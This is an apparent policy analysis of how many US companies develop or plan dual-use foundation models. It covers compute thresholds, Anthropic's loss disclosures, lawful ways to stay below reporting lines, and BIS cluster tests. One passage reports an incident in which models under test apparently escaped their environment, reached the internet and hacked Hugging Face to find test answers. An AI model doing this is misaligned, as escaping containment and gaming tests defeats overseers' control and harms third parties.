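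Reinforcement learning does not explain the gap, because the figures include the stages after pretraining. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified this on X, as backslashN noted.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, he also wrote that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26, even if it placed no limits on the speed of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the connection between a model's ability and the size of the one run that produced it has weakened.

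Outsiders had generally guessed too high. Nesov had estimated that a model in the Claude Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each of them, which works out to 3 × 10^26 operations, well above the line. After the disclosure he revised the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Together, the two changes cut the result by a factor of four and moved the model below the line. Such estimates are sensitive to small changes because, if an estimator assumes that the number of tokens is a multiple of the number of parameters, any error in the parameters enters the formula twice.

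The disclosure does not necessarily mean that the test would miscount companies, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. One such run would be enough to make Anthropic a developer under the proposed rule. A government using the test in 2026 would then have listed Anthropic, but it would not have learned about some of the company's best models until it asked. That gap would be acceptable in an assessment of supply, but it would be a weakness in an assessment of hostile use.

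The count misses any company that does all its training below the compute threshold. Such a company would never file a notification about a training run, and without plans for a larger run, it wouldn't be counted among the companies planning to develop a dual-use model. If Kaplan's prediction comes true, there will be companies like this. The test might then include companies that train inefficiently and leave out some that get the same results with less compute.

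### The incident McCandlish cited

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs of training compute may miss some highly capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research. He expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Developers normally keep their training compute secret, and he acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively.

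He also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. According to a hearing notice from the California State Assembly, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. California already had a law on frontier models, SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold, but state officials concluded that the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

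Compute may not have been the reason. SB 53 requires developers to report only certain kinds of incidents. A developer that loses control of a model, for instance, has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt when the models broke into Hugging Face. The incident might have gone unreported even if the compute line had been ten times lower. It is therefore good evidence that the law had a gap, but weaker evidence about the 10^26 test. It also has little bearing on a count of companies, because OpenAI would be on the list if any of its other training runs had passed the line.

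### What a line at 10^25 would add

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, which McCandlish said would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He cannot see their figures, but he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that California legislators introduced a bill on December 7, AB 1, that would adopt the lower threshold.

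The lower line would add only companies whose largest run falls between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning's intervals suggest that slightly more than twice as many models will have exceeded 10^25 as 10^26 by the end of 2028, but the number of companies should grow by less. Suppose the eight imaginary American companies have 20 models above 10^26, and lowering the line doubles that to 40. If the same eight companies trained 14 of the added models, the other six could come from at most six new companies, bringing the number of companies to no more than 14.

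Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would add companies with less money. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours of H100 time, and 10^25 take about 7 million. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the cost of the final training run falls from roughly $140 million to $14 million. A company could reach 10^25 by renting 10,000 H100s for 29 days. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, so the number of companies able to reach the threshold would increase much more than the number that have reached it. Companies that plan to develop such a model would be even harder to count, because a company can arrange a one-month rental quickly.

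*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. But most companies that spend $14 million on a training run will probably end up with an unremarkable model, so a government that questions all of them will spend much of its time on companies it doesn't need to worry about.

A threshold ten times lower may not stay adequate for long either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of many tests into a single scale of capability, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only 15 months of progress. More than three years have passed since the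 order. To cover models as capable as those 10^26 operations could produce in October 2023, the threshold would now have to be near 4 × 10^23. This extrapolation is crude, since the sixfold rate is an average and not every company knows the latest methods. But Epoch AI already knew of hundreds of models above 10^23 in May 2025, so a threshold that kept falling to match the fixed definition would soon include a large part of the industry.

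### Lawful ways to stay below a threshold

A company can stay below a compute threshold without cheating, because several common ways of making models cheaper also reduce the training compute it would report.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a large model with 10^12 active parameters generates 10^13 tokens of examples, and a small model with 2 × 10^11 parameters is trained on them. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Generating the examples takes another 2 × 10^25, and training the large model may have taken more than 10^26, but neither counts as part of the small model's training run. If one company trained both models, it is on the list anyway because of the large one. But a company that trains only the small model, with the permission of the large model's developer, can acquire much of the large model's ability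 without using close to 10^26 operations.

Lawmakers can partly fix this problem by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European Union's AI Act does. In this example, the total would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, above the Act's threshold of 10^25 but well below the American one. Counting the large model's training compute too would close the gap, but it would also classify a start-up that bought a few thousand examples from a large model as a frontier developer.

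A company might also download a model whose weights are public and use 10^25 operations to train it to write software. If the law counts only the company's own training, the company is below 10^26, even though the finished model took far more compute in total. Counting all the training, however, would make a graduate student who fine-tunes the same model over a weekend a developer. It would be sensible to count the original training only when the new training is substantial compared with it, though somebody would have to choose the fraction. The company may also not know how much compute the original took, because the organization that released it may never have disclosed the figure.

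Splitting the work can have the same effect within one company. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining from earlier versions of their models. A company might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then improve it in three stages of 1.5 × 10^25 each, releasing a new version every time. No single stage reaches 10^26, but the total passes it with the second improvement, to 1.1 × 10^26, and a cumulative rule would include the company from then on. SB 53 uses a cumulative rule, adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. BIS's definition covered every kind of training, but the duty applied to a "training run", and a company could have argued that each stage was a separate one.

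Cumulative counting does not help when a company divides training among separate models. A company could train five specialists with 3 × 10^25 operations each, in subjects such as chemistry and programming, and add a small program that sends each question to the right one. Customers would see a single product that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to make. A rule could combine models that a company sells as one system, but companies that connect several models for ordinary engineering reasons would then have to work out which ones to add together. A corporate group could also divide its training among subsidiaries unless the rule counted the subsidiaries together.

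### Measuring ability instead

All of these repairs keep compute as the test and are meant to measure it more completely. They would have little effect on a developer that has better algorithms, which is the problem Anthropic's disclosure exposed.

An alternative is to measure what models can do. Pretraining loss is one candidate, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it in setting common limits on their progress. It is available before reinforcement learning begins, so it would give a government earlier warning than tests of the finished model. But Kaplan objected that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. As 机器之心 reported, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss could therefore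 have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also pointed out that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no downside, since customers do not buy a model for its pretraining loss. For a national count, companies would also all have to measure loss on the same text, because a loss measured on one company's private code can't be compared with a loss another company measures on different data.

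An index of results on many tests, like the one Anthropic used, would be closer to what the definition describes. It would also be harder to manipulate, because a company that deliberately lowered its model's scores would usually have a worse product to sell. Kaplan proposed using such an index together with loss, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. However, a company with no finished model has no score, so a capability test can identify developers but not planners.

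A government could use compute to decide which companies to question, then count only those whose models are capable enough. For instance, every company planning a training run above 10^25 could send a short notification, and those whose finished models scored above a certain level could be listed as developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* likewise advises combining compute with other measures. This approach would also make errors in the compute threshold less serious, since a company that crossed it with an unremarkable model would only have to send the notification. A company with unusually good algorithms could still build a capable model while staying below 10^25, so the government would also need a way to find companies that never notified it.

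Whoever sets these thresholds will have to change them, probably more than once. BIS expected to update its thresholds by regulation. California's first attempt was less flexible because legislators, before passing SB 53, removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer (California State Assembly, 2025).

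## Which US companies are training these models or preparing to

As of December 2026, eight American companies have their own large general model that probably meets the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Outsiders cannot confirm this for all eight, because most of the companies keep their training compute secret and nobody has published a ruling on which models are dangerous enough to qualify.

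| Company | Recent large model | Training compute | Model in training or planned | Confidence that it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Undisclosed; outside estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra | An unreleased model existed in November 2026 | Very high |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed; outside guesses near 10^27 for Claude Mythos Preview | Three unreleased models; next pretraining run due in January 2027 | Very high |
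| Google | Gemini 4 | Undisclosed; one of its models is among the seven highest outside estimates | Likely, given its regular releases | Very high |
| Meta | Muse series | Undisclosed; one of its models is among the seven highest outside estimates | Likely, given how much computing its AI lab uses | High |
| SpaceX | Grok series | Outside estimate of 4.64 × 10^26 for Grok-3 | Likely, for the same reason | Very high |
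| Amazon | Ergo | Unknown | Likely, given a release on December 1, 2026 | Fairly high |
| Microsoft | MAI-Thinking-1 | Unknown | Likely, since it has built its own research team | Fairly high |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Roughly 4 × 10^24, by inference | Likely, since the model is one of a series | Moderate |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the first five as the largest frontier developers. SpaceX is included because it absorbed xAI, which made the Grok models. Databases still record older Grok models under xAI, so anyone who counts developers by name has to merge the two entries.

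### Disclosures, outside estimates and test results

The best evidence of a model's training compute is a statement from the company that trained it. Such statements are rare and usually partial. Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 operations, but did not give a figure for each. OpenAI has published a chart of its models' pretraining losses without their training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart and wished for a version with training operations on the horizontal axis.

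When companies don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI maintains the largest public database of AI models, with more than 3,700 entries according to its *AI scaling*. Epoch AI looks first for a published figure and, if there is none, tries to estimate one from the hardware, the length of the training run, or the size of the model and its data.

*Compute-intensive models*, a table of the largest training runs, lists Grok-3 at 4.64 × 10^26 operations. The estimate is based on how long xAI trained the model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on what xAI said about the compute used for Grok-2. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size would need about 134 days to perform that many operations. The figure could easily be wrong by half, but it would have to be more than four times too high for Grok-3 to fall below the threshold of 10^26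 operations.

Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run trends, summarized the database in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, and the top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. All seven almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations to train. Grok-3 is estimated at 4.64 × 10^26, so if it is no longer in the top seven, all seven are above that figure. If it still is, some of the others could be smaller, but a Meta or Google model could be below 10^26 only if almost nobody had trained anything larger in the 21 months since Grok-3 came out.

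No Anthropic model is in the top seven, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models are all smaller. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI considers notable have no compute figure. Many of those are the newest leading models, so the database is least complete for the models that matter most to a current count.

The third kind of evidence is how well a model performs. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with at least 10^25 operations, it used benchmark scores to find candidates whose compute was undisclosed. Image and video models have few standardized benchmarks, so for those it considered which outputs users preferred and how much computing power the developer had. It identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

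Test scores are much better evidence of ability than of compute. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding programming test, and 94.5 percent of the problems in the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. Microsoft also found it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. This is weak evidence that Microsoft completed a training run near 10^26, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to be smaller than that, and a model that matches one of them may well be smaller too. But the definition depends on what a model can do, so the scores are good evidence that Microsoft belongs in the count.

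Research by Magic, a competing start-up, offers a way to estimate how much compute Nvidia used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* compares models trained with Magic's method to several open models, measuring how well each predicts mathematical reasoning that it did not see in training. Lower scores are better. Magic's models scored 0.647 with about 10^23 operations and 0.587 with about 10^24. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.619, which Magic's method would reach with somewhat under 3 × 10^23 operations. Magic calculates that Nvidia used 15 times that amount, which puts Nemotron 3 Ultra at around 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the federal threshold.

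That would have kept Nvidia out of a count based on 10^26 operations, but it is less clear that it should keep Nvidia out of one based on the definition. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, 4 × 10^24 operations in 2026 produce a more capable model than 10^26 did when President Biden signed the order. Nvidia is still the least certain of the eight companies on the list, because it may not use the best methods and a score on mathematical text is a poor guide to whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

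### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimated and then disclosed

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a week after Grok-3. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, described the two as the start of a new generation of much larger models. In a correction that Willison (2025) reproduced, Mollick wrote that Anthropic had contacted him and told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

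Renting chips costs about $14 million for every 10^25 operations, so the model's training cost of $30 million to $50 million implies roughly 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 operations. Estimates above 10^26 were therefore too high by a factor of at least 2.5, and probably more.

Anthropic's loss figures, published almost two years later, help explain why outsiders mistook a better-trained model for a bigger one. 机器之心 reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its updated version (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, although their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The simplest explanation is that the improvement came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

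Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, describes Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model to date. Anthropic has not disclosed how much computation it used to train the model, but there are estimates. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed around 10^27 operations, starting from the company's overall supply of computing.

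A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on LessWrong, got there in more steps:

1. In late 2025, each leading AI company had one to two gigawatts of computing in total. Assume that 300 megawatts went to one training run.
2. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s.
3. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second each, using 8-bit numbers, they have a combined peak speed of 4 × 10^20.
4. Three months at 40 percent utilization gives about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

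If Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, the result is about 6 × 10^26. It might also have used fewer chips or trained for less time. The two guesses do not really confirm each other, since both start from the company's total computing supply and assume a share for one model. But Anthropic has probably passed the 10^26 line, because even the lower figure would have to be six times too high for Mythos Preview to fall below it. The best-documented error of this kind, Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4, was about four times too high.

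### Models that exist but that nobody can buy

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess what the leading companies had trained but not released. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) counted 13 models on OpenAI's chart, including one that the company marked only as internal.

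That model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model OpenAI had released. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, the gap between the two models is about ten weeks of progress. The estimate is rough because it assumes a straight line through a handful of points, and because OpenAI measured the losses on a small set of its own code.

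Anthropic replied twelve days later with a chart that included three unreleased models. 机器之心 reported their figures, which can be set beside those of the two strongest models Anthropic had released:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
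| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(These losses are not comparable with OpenAI's.)

Anthropic's September internal model scored higher than the best model the company was selling in November. According to Kaplan's caption, as 机器之心 reported it, the model with the lowest loss is the most capable one Anthropic has deployed internally. Its staff can therefore use a considerably stronger model than its customers can.

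These four internal models represent at least two separate training runs, since one is OpenAI's and three are Anthropic's, and at most four, but there is very little evidence for choosing a number in that range. Anthropic's August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, so it might be an earlier version of the same model. In the thread that backslashN started, Nesov says he thinks even the strongest internal Claude may be a new model of the same size as Fable, built with better methods.

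The four models don't change the count of companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already on the list, but they do affect what a government would learn from it. An official who asked both companies in November for red-team results on their best products would have received results for the second-best model each company had.

Mowshowitz has called on Google and other frontier developers to publish their losses as well. If they don't, the number of strong unreleased models in the United States will remain unknown, though it is presumably well above four.

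An unreleased model changes the number of companies only if its developer has released nothing else. Such a company could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and stay out of Epoch AI's database indefinitely, because the database includes only publicly known models. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period usually become known. That assumption was reasonable for companies that needed customers, but it is less reliable for a company that can keep raising money without selling anything.

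### How far a count of releases lags behind

Even when a company releases its model, a count based on releases records it late. According to *GPT-6*, an analyst's reference page, GPT-6 Astra's training began in about January 2026 and pretraining ended in about July. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

If OpenAI had started at the start of January and performed the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over six months, the run would have passed 10^26 in about three weeks. A count of released models would have first included the model in September, more than seven months after the run crossed that threshold. Epoch AI then needed time to estimate its compute.

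Under BIS's proposed reporting rule, OpenAI would have had to include the run in its notification of October 15, 2025, if it had planned the run by then. BIS would then have known about the model almost eleven months before the public could use it.

The delay before release affects a count of developers only when a company has not yet released a large model. A start-up with the same schedule as GPT-6 Astra would have been training a model of record size from January to July without appearing on any list based on releases.

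### Smaller and newer candidates

Several other companies have the money or the staff to join the eight. Apple, the largest of them, trains its own models for its phones and computers, but in January 2026 it and Google announced that the next generation would be based on Gemini. Apple could still do a great deal of further training on top of Gemini, which BIS would have counted as training. The count should exclude Apple unless there is some sign that it does so on a very large scale.

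In October 2025, Reflection AI announced that it had raised $2 billion to build frontier models with open weights. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, also raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open models that other organizations made. Offering that service doesn't require a large training run, but the company has said it also wants to develop its own models.

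Safe Superintelligence is the clearest American example of a company that a count based on model releases could miss. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in 2024 and raised about $3 billion by the following spring. The founders said at the outset that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that they would sell nothing before it. It is hard to see how they could build that without training large models. There is no public information on how large any such models are or whether any is finished.

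Magic is much less well known than these three but has published more. Its chart shows that a model trained with about 10^24 operations predicted the mathematical text better than Nemotron 3 Ultra did. If its other results were as good, the company might qualify under the definition while using a hundredth of the threshold. But one measure on one kind of text is too little to establish that. The curve beyond Magic's largest run projects what more compute would achieve, and is not evidence that the company has booked that compute.

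### From an aim to a date

Under the executive order, almost anything from a remark in an interview to a signed contract for chips could count as intent. The evidence for companies' plans varies about as widely.

Palazzolo's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* discusses OpenAI's stated aim of automating AI research by 2028. OpenAI will surely have to train more models to get there, but the aim doesn't commit it to a particular run, size or starting date. Pachocki's remark that 2027 could bring another avalanche of pretraining advances, highlighted in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), is even weaker evidence of a planned run because it is a forecast about the technology. If OpenAI were not already a developer, neither statement would justify adding it to a list of companies with a run planned in the next six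 months.

A funded project is stronger evidence. In December 2025, The Information reported that Brett Adcock, the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, had launched a new AI lab with $100 million. The final training run for a model at 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million in rented chips, which is more than the lab's entire budget, though it could afford a run at 10^25. Reflection AI, with twenty times as much money, could pay for a run above the federal threshold and have most of its funds left.

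A company that has raised money may still never start a training run. Its investors may withdraw, or its founders may decide that fine-tuning someone else's open model is a better business. An official would want to know whether the company has reserved chips, for how long, and whether the chips are in one cluster, but companies seldom announce this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on November 30, 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He had already called for a slowdown in AI development in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails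 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Before Anthropic's disclosure he had expected four times as many, so the figure deserves little weight, but it is 15 times the threshold. Under the BIS proposal, Anthropic would have had to report a November run in its notification of July 15, 2026, if it had planned the run by that date. Delaying the run to January would not have removed the company from the count, because January was within six months of the next notification in October.

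Outsiders know about this run only because Amodei chose to mention that it was late. If the run had started on time, Anthropic might have said nothing about it until it released the model.

### Five, eight or at least thirteen

The low count includes only companies with at least one model that outside evidence puts above 10^26 operations. There are five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. This count comes closest to the number of companies that would have reported a completed training run to BIS. Anthropic's inclusion depends on guesses about Mythos Preview. Accepting only disclosures and database estimates would reduce the count to four, but it would be strange to leave out a company with some of the strongest models in the world.

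The middle count adds Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, for a total of eight. It includes companies that have trained their own large general model, if that model is probably capable enough to meet the definition, whatever its training compute. Eight is the best single answer to BIS's question about developers, because BIS defined these models by what they can do and used compute only as a stand-in. It is less certain than five, because nobody has published red-team results that would settle whether all three added companies qualify.

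The high count, at least 13, adds any company that has raised $100 million or more to build its own AI models, even if it has released none and has no training run scheduled. Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence, Magic and Adcock's lab qualify under that rule. They are candidates for BIS's group of planners, though perhaps only some will ever train the kind of model the government had in mind. Other start-ups have raised as much, and the count would miss any company that raised its money quietly, so 13 is a minimum.

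## Deciding when a computing cluster is large enough to report

BIS also wanted to count the companies that had the hardware to develop a dual-use foundation model, whether or not they trained anything. To find them it proposed a test of the machines. In the Federal Register notice, a cluster was large enough to report if it met both of these conditions:

- Data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) "transitively connected" its machines.
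- Its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was above 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity".

### What the conditions are for

The networking condition excludes a company that owns many chips but couldn't use them for one large training run, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for one another's results. Almost no cluster would qualify without the word "transitively", because nobody wires thousands of machines directly to one another.

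The Biden administration had required only 100 Gbit/s in the executive order. Data center networking equipment mostly comes in speeds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so in practice BIS's change would have excluded clusters with 200 Gbit/s links. BIS did not explain the change or specify whether to measure the speed per chip, per machine or per cable. In a datasheet for its Vera Rubin systems, NVIDIA compares them with an older machine that has four chips and 200 Gbit/s of networking for each. A cluster of those machines would fail the test if the speed were measured per chip, but pass if it were measured per machine, at 800 Gbit/s.

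The speed condition is based on a cluster's theoretical maximum, which its owner can calculate from the number of chips and the manufacturer's specifications. Actual speed depends on the job and the engineers' skill, so if the condition used that instead, two owners of identical machines could report different figures.

Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. An H100 doubles its rated speed if half of a model's parameters are zeros in a regular pattern, which is rare during training. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure anyway, and it is easy to use by mistake. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for clients, gives the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers as 1,979 teraflops, or 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. That is the speed with sparsity, which is twice the ordinary (or "dense") speed. A company relying on the guide could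 have thought its cluster was twice as fast as it was, because the order lacked BIS's two extra words and did not mention sparsity.

### How many chips reach the line

The number of chips needed is 10^20 divided by the dense speed of one chip. The table gives this number for the H100, Nvidia's current Rubin chip and two of Google's TPUs.

| Chip | Number format | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed |
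|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | about 5,700 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | about 2,900 |
| Google Ironwood | probably 8-bit | 4.6 × 10^15 | about 21,700 |
| Google TPU 8t | 4-bit | 1.26 × 10^16 | about 7,900 |

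Google groups its chips into pods. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, a pod of Ironwood, the seventh generation, has 9,216 chips and performs 4.25 × 10^19 operations per second, so an owner would need three pods to pass the reporting threshold. One pod is enough with the TPU 8t, the eighth-generation training chip that Google announced in 2026. At the 4-bit speed given in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, a pod of 9,600 of these chips performs 1.21 × 10^20 operations per second. Google has since added two more systems to the eighth generation, announced on November 9 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat 2026).

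### The missing number format

The table gives more than one answer for the same chip because the BIS rule covered "integer or floating-point operations" of any kind, without specifying a number format. For Rubin, the choice between 16 and 4 bits changes the answer by a factor of almost nine. An owner of 10,000 Rubin chips would be well below the reporting threshold at 16 bits but at more than three times the threshold at 4 bits.

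The words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the fastest number format, and "for AI training" seems to limit the choice to formats that developers can train in. In 2024 that meant 8 bits, although a company that trained only with 16-bit numbers could reasonably have argued for using that format instead. NVIDIA now publishes a 4-bit speed for Rubin that it labels a training speed, so on the most natural reading, the reporting threshold today is about 2,900 Rubin chips.

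That is a much smaller installation than BIS had in mind. Nvidia puts 72 of these chips in a rack and 40,000 in its design for a 100-megawatt data center, so 2,900 would fill 40 racks and draw about 7 megawatts. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be above its thresholds and described them as "well-resourced technology companies", but a bank or a large university could plausibly run 40 racks.

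BIS already had a formula, in its export controls on AI chips, that avoids most of this problem. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation and takes the highest result. The H100 gets the same score at 16 bits as at 8, and Rubin the same at 8 bits as at 4. If BIS had written the cluster threshold in those units, owners would have had little to argue about. CCIA (2024), a trade association for internet and computer companies, asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring compute. That guidance would have had to include a rule on number formats.

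### Why 10^20 goes with 10^26

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at 40 percent utilization, performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The hardware test in effect covered companies that could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

The one-month training time is a choice, however, and a company willing to train for longer can use a smaller cluster. A cluster half as large would need 58 days, and one a tenth as large would need 290. The owner of 5,050 H100s could thus train a model above the federal threshold in under a year without owning a reportable cluster. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a capable model. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, so a month on a cluster too small to report can now be enough for a very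 capable model.

The two thresholds also have to use the same number format to match. If an owner counts 2,900 Rubin chips at their 4-bit speed but trains with 16-bit numbers, the run takes about 250 days. Training in 4 bits without losing accuracy is harder, so some companies that qualify at 4 bits could not in practice finish such a run in a month.

### Two sites, or one building in parts

Suppose a cloud company has 30,000 H100s in Ohio and 30,000 in Indiana. At 8 bits, each site performs about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, below the reporting threshold, but together they perform about 1.19 × 10^20, above it. Under the order, the company would have had nothing to report, because a cluster's machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". BIS dropped those words from the rule, so if a link of more than 300 Gbit/s joins the sites, they arguably form one reportable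 cluster.

"Arguably" is necessary because BIS kept the phrase "data center networking" in the operative text, which could mean only the network inside a building. BIS probably intended to include linked sites, since it otherwise had little reason to delete the requirement that the machines be in one place. Developers were already moving toward training across linked sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. Google Cloud now advertises a network that can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster.

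But the rule as written would also have counted sites as one cluster when they cannot usefully train a model together. A single 400 Gbit/s cable between Ohio and Indiana would satisfy the networking condition, but shared among 30,000 chips, it would give each about 13 Mbit/s, slower than most home internet connections. A better test would have compared the link's total capacity with the number of chips at each end.

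The reverse problem arises inside a single building. A company might have 100,000 H100s in four halls, with 400 Gbit/s links inside each hall and 200 Gbit/s links between them. The order would have counted these as one cluster, at almost twice the reporting threshold for speed if measured at 8 bits. Under the rule they would be four clusters, each at about half the threshold, and the owner would report none of them. Replacing a few cables and switches between the halls would turn them into one reportable cluster, even though no chips were added.

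Some owners might choose such a layout to avoid reporting. Morrison Foerster expected the order to encourage clusters just below the threshold, and pointed out that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in American export controls. But slower links between halls would make the largest training runs less efficient, so avoiding a confidential report this way would be a real disadvantage for a company that wanted to do such runs. A cloud company that rents each hall to a different customer would lose very little.

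Whether linked sites or halls are treated as one cluster matters less for counting companies than for counting clusters. Google is one hardware holder whether its million chips form one cluster or ten, because at least one of its sites meets the threshold alone. The treatment of links changes the number of companies only when none of a company's sites or halls meets the threshold by itself.

### Training on many small clusters

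Developers can also train a model across clusters with slow connections between them by changing the training method. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model on different data for perhaps a hundred steps. The clusters then exchange the changes to their copies, average them, and continue from the result. Because they communicate this rarely instead of after every step, they need only a small fraction of the usual network traffic.

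Training runs over ordinary internet connections are still small compared with those of the leading companies. One of the largest is Covenant-72B, which the Templar project trained on machines belonging to separate participants. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or roughly a 200th of the federal threshold. The leading developers have probably done much larger runs across their private networks, but they seldom disclose how many sites a run used.

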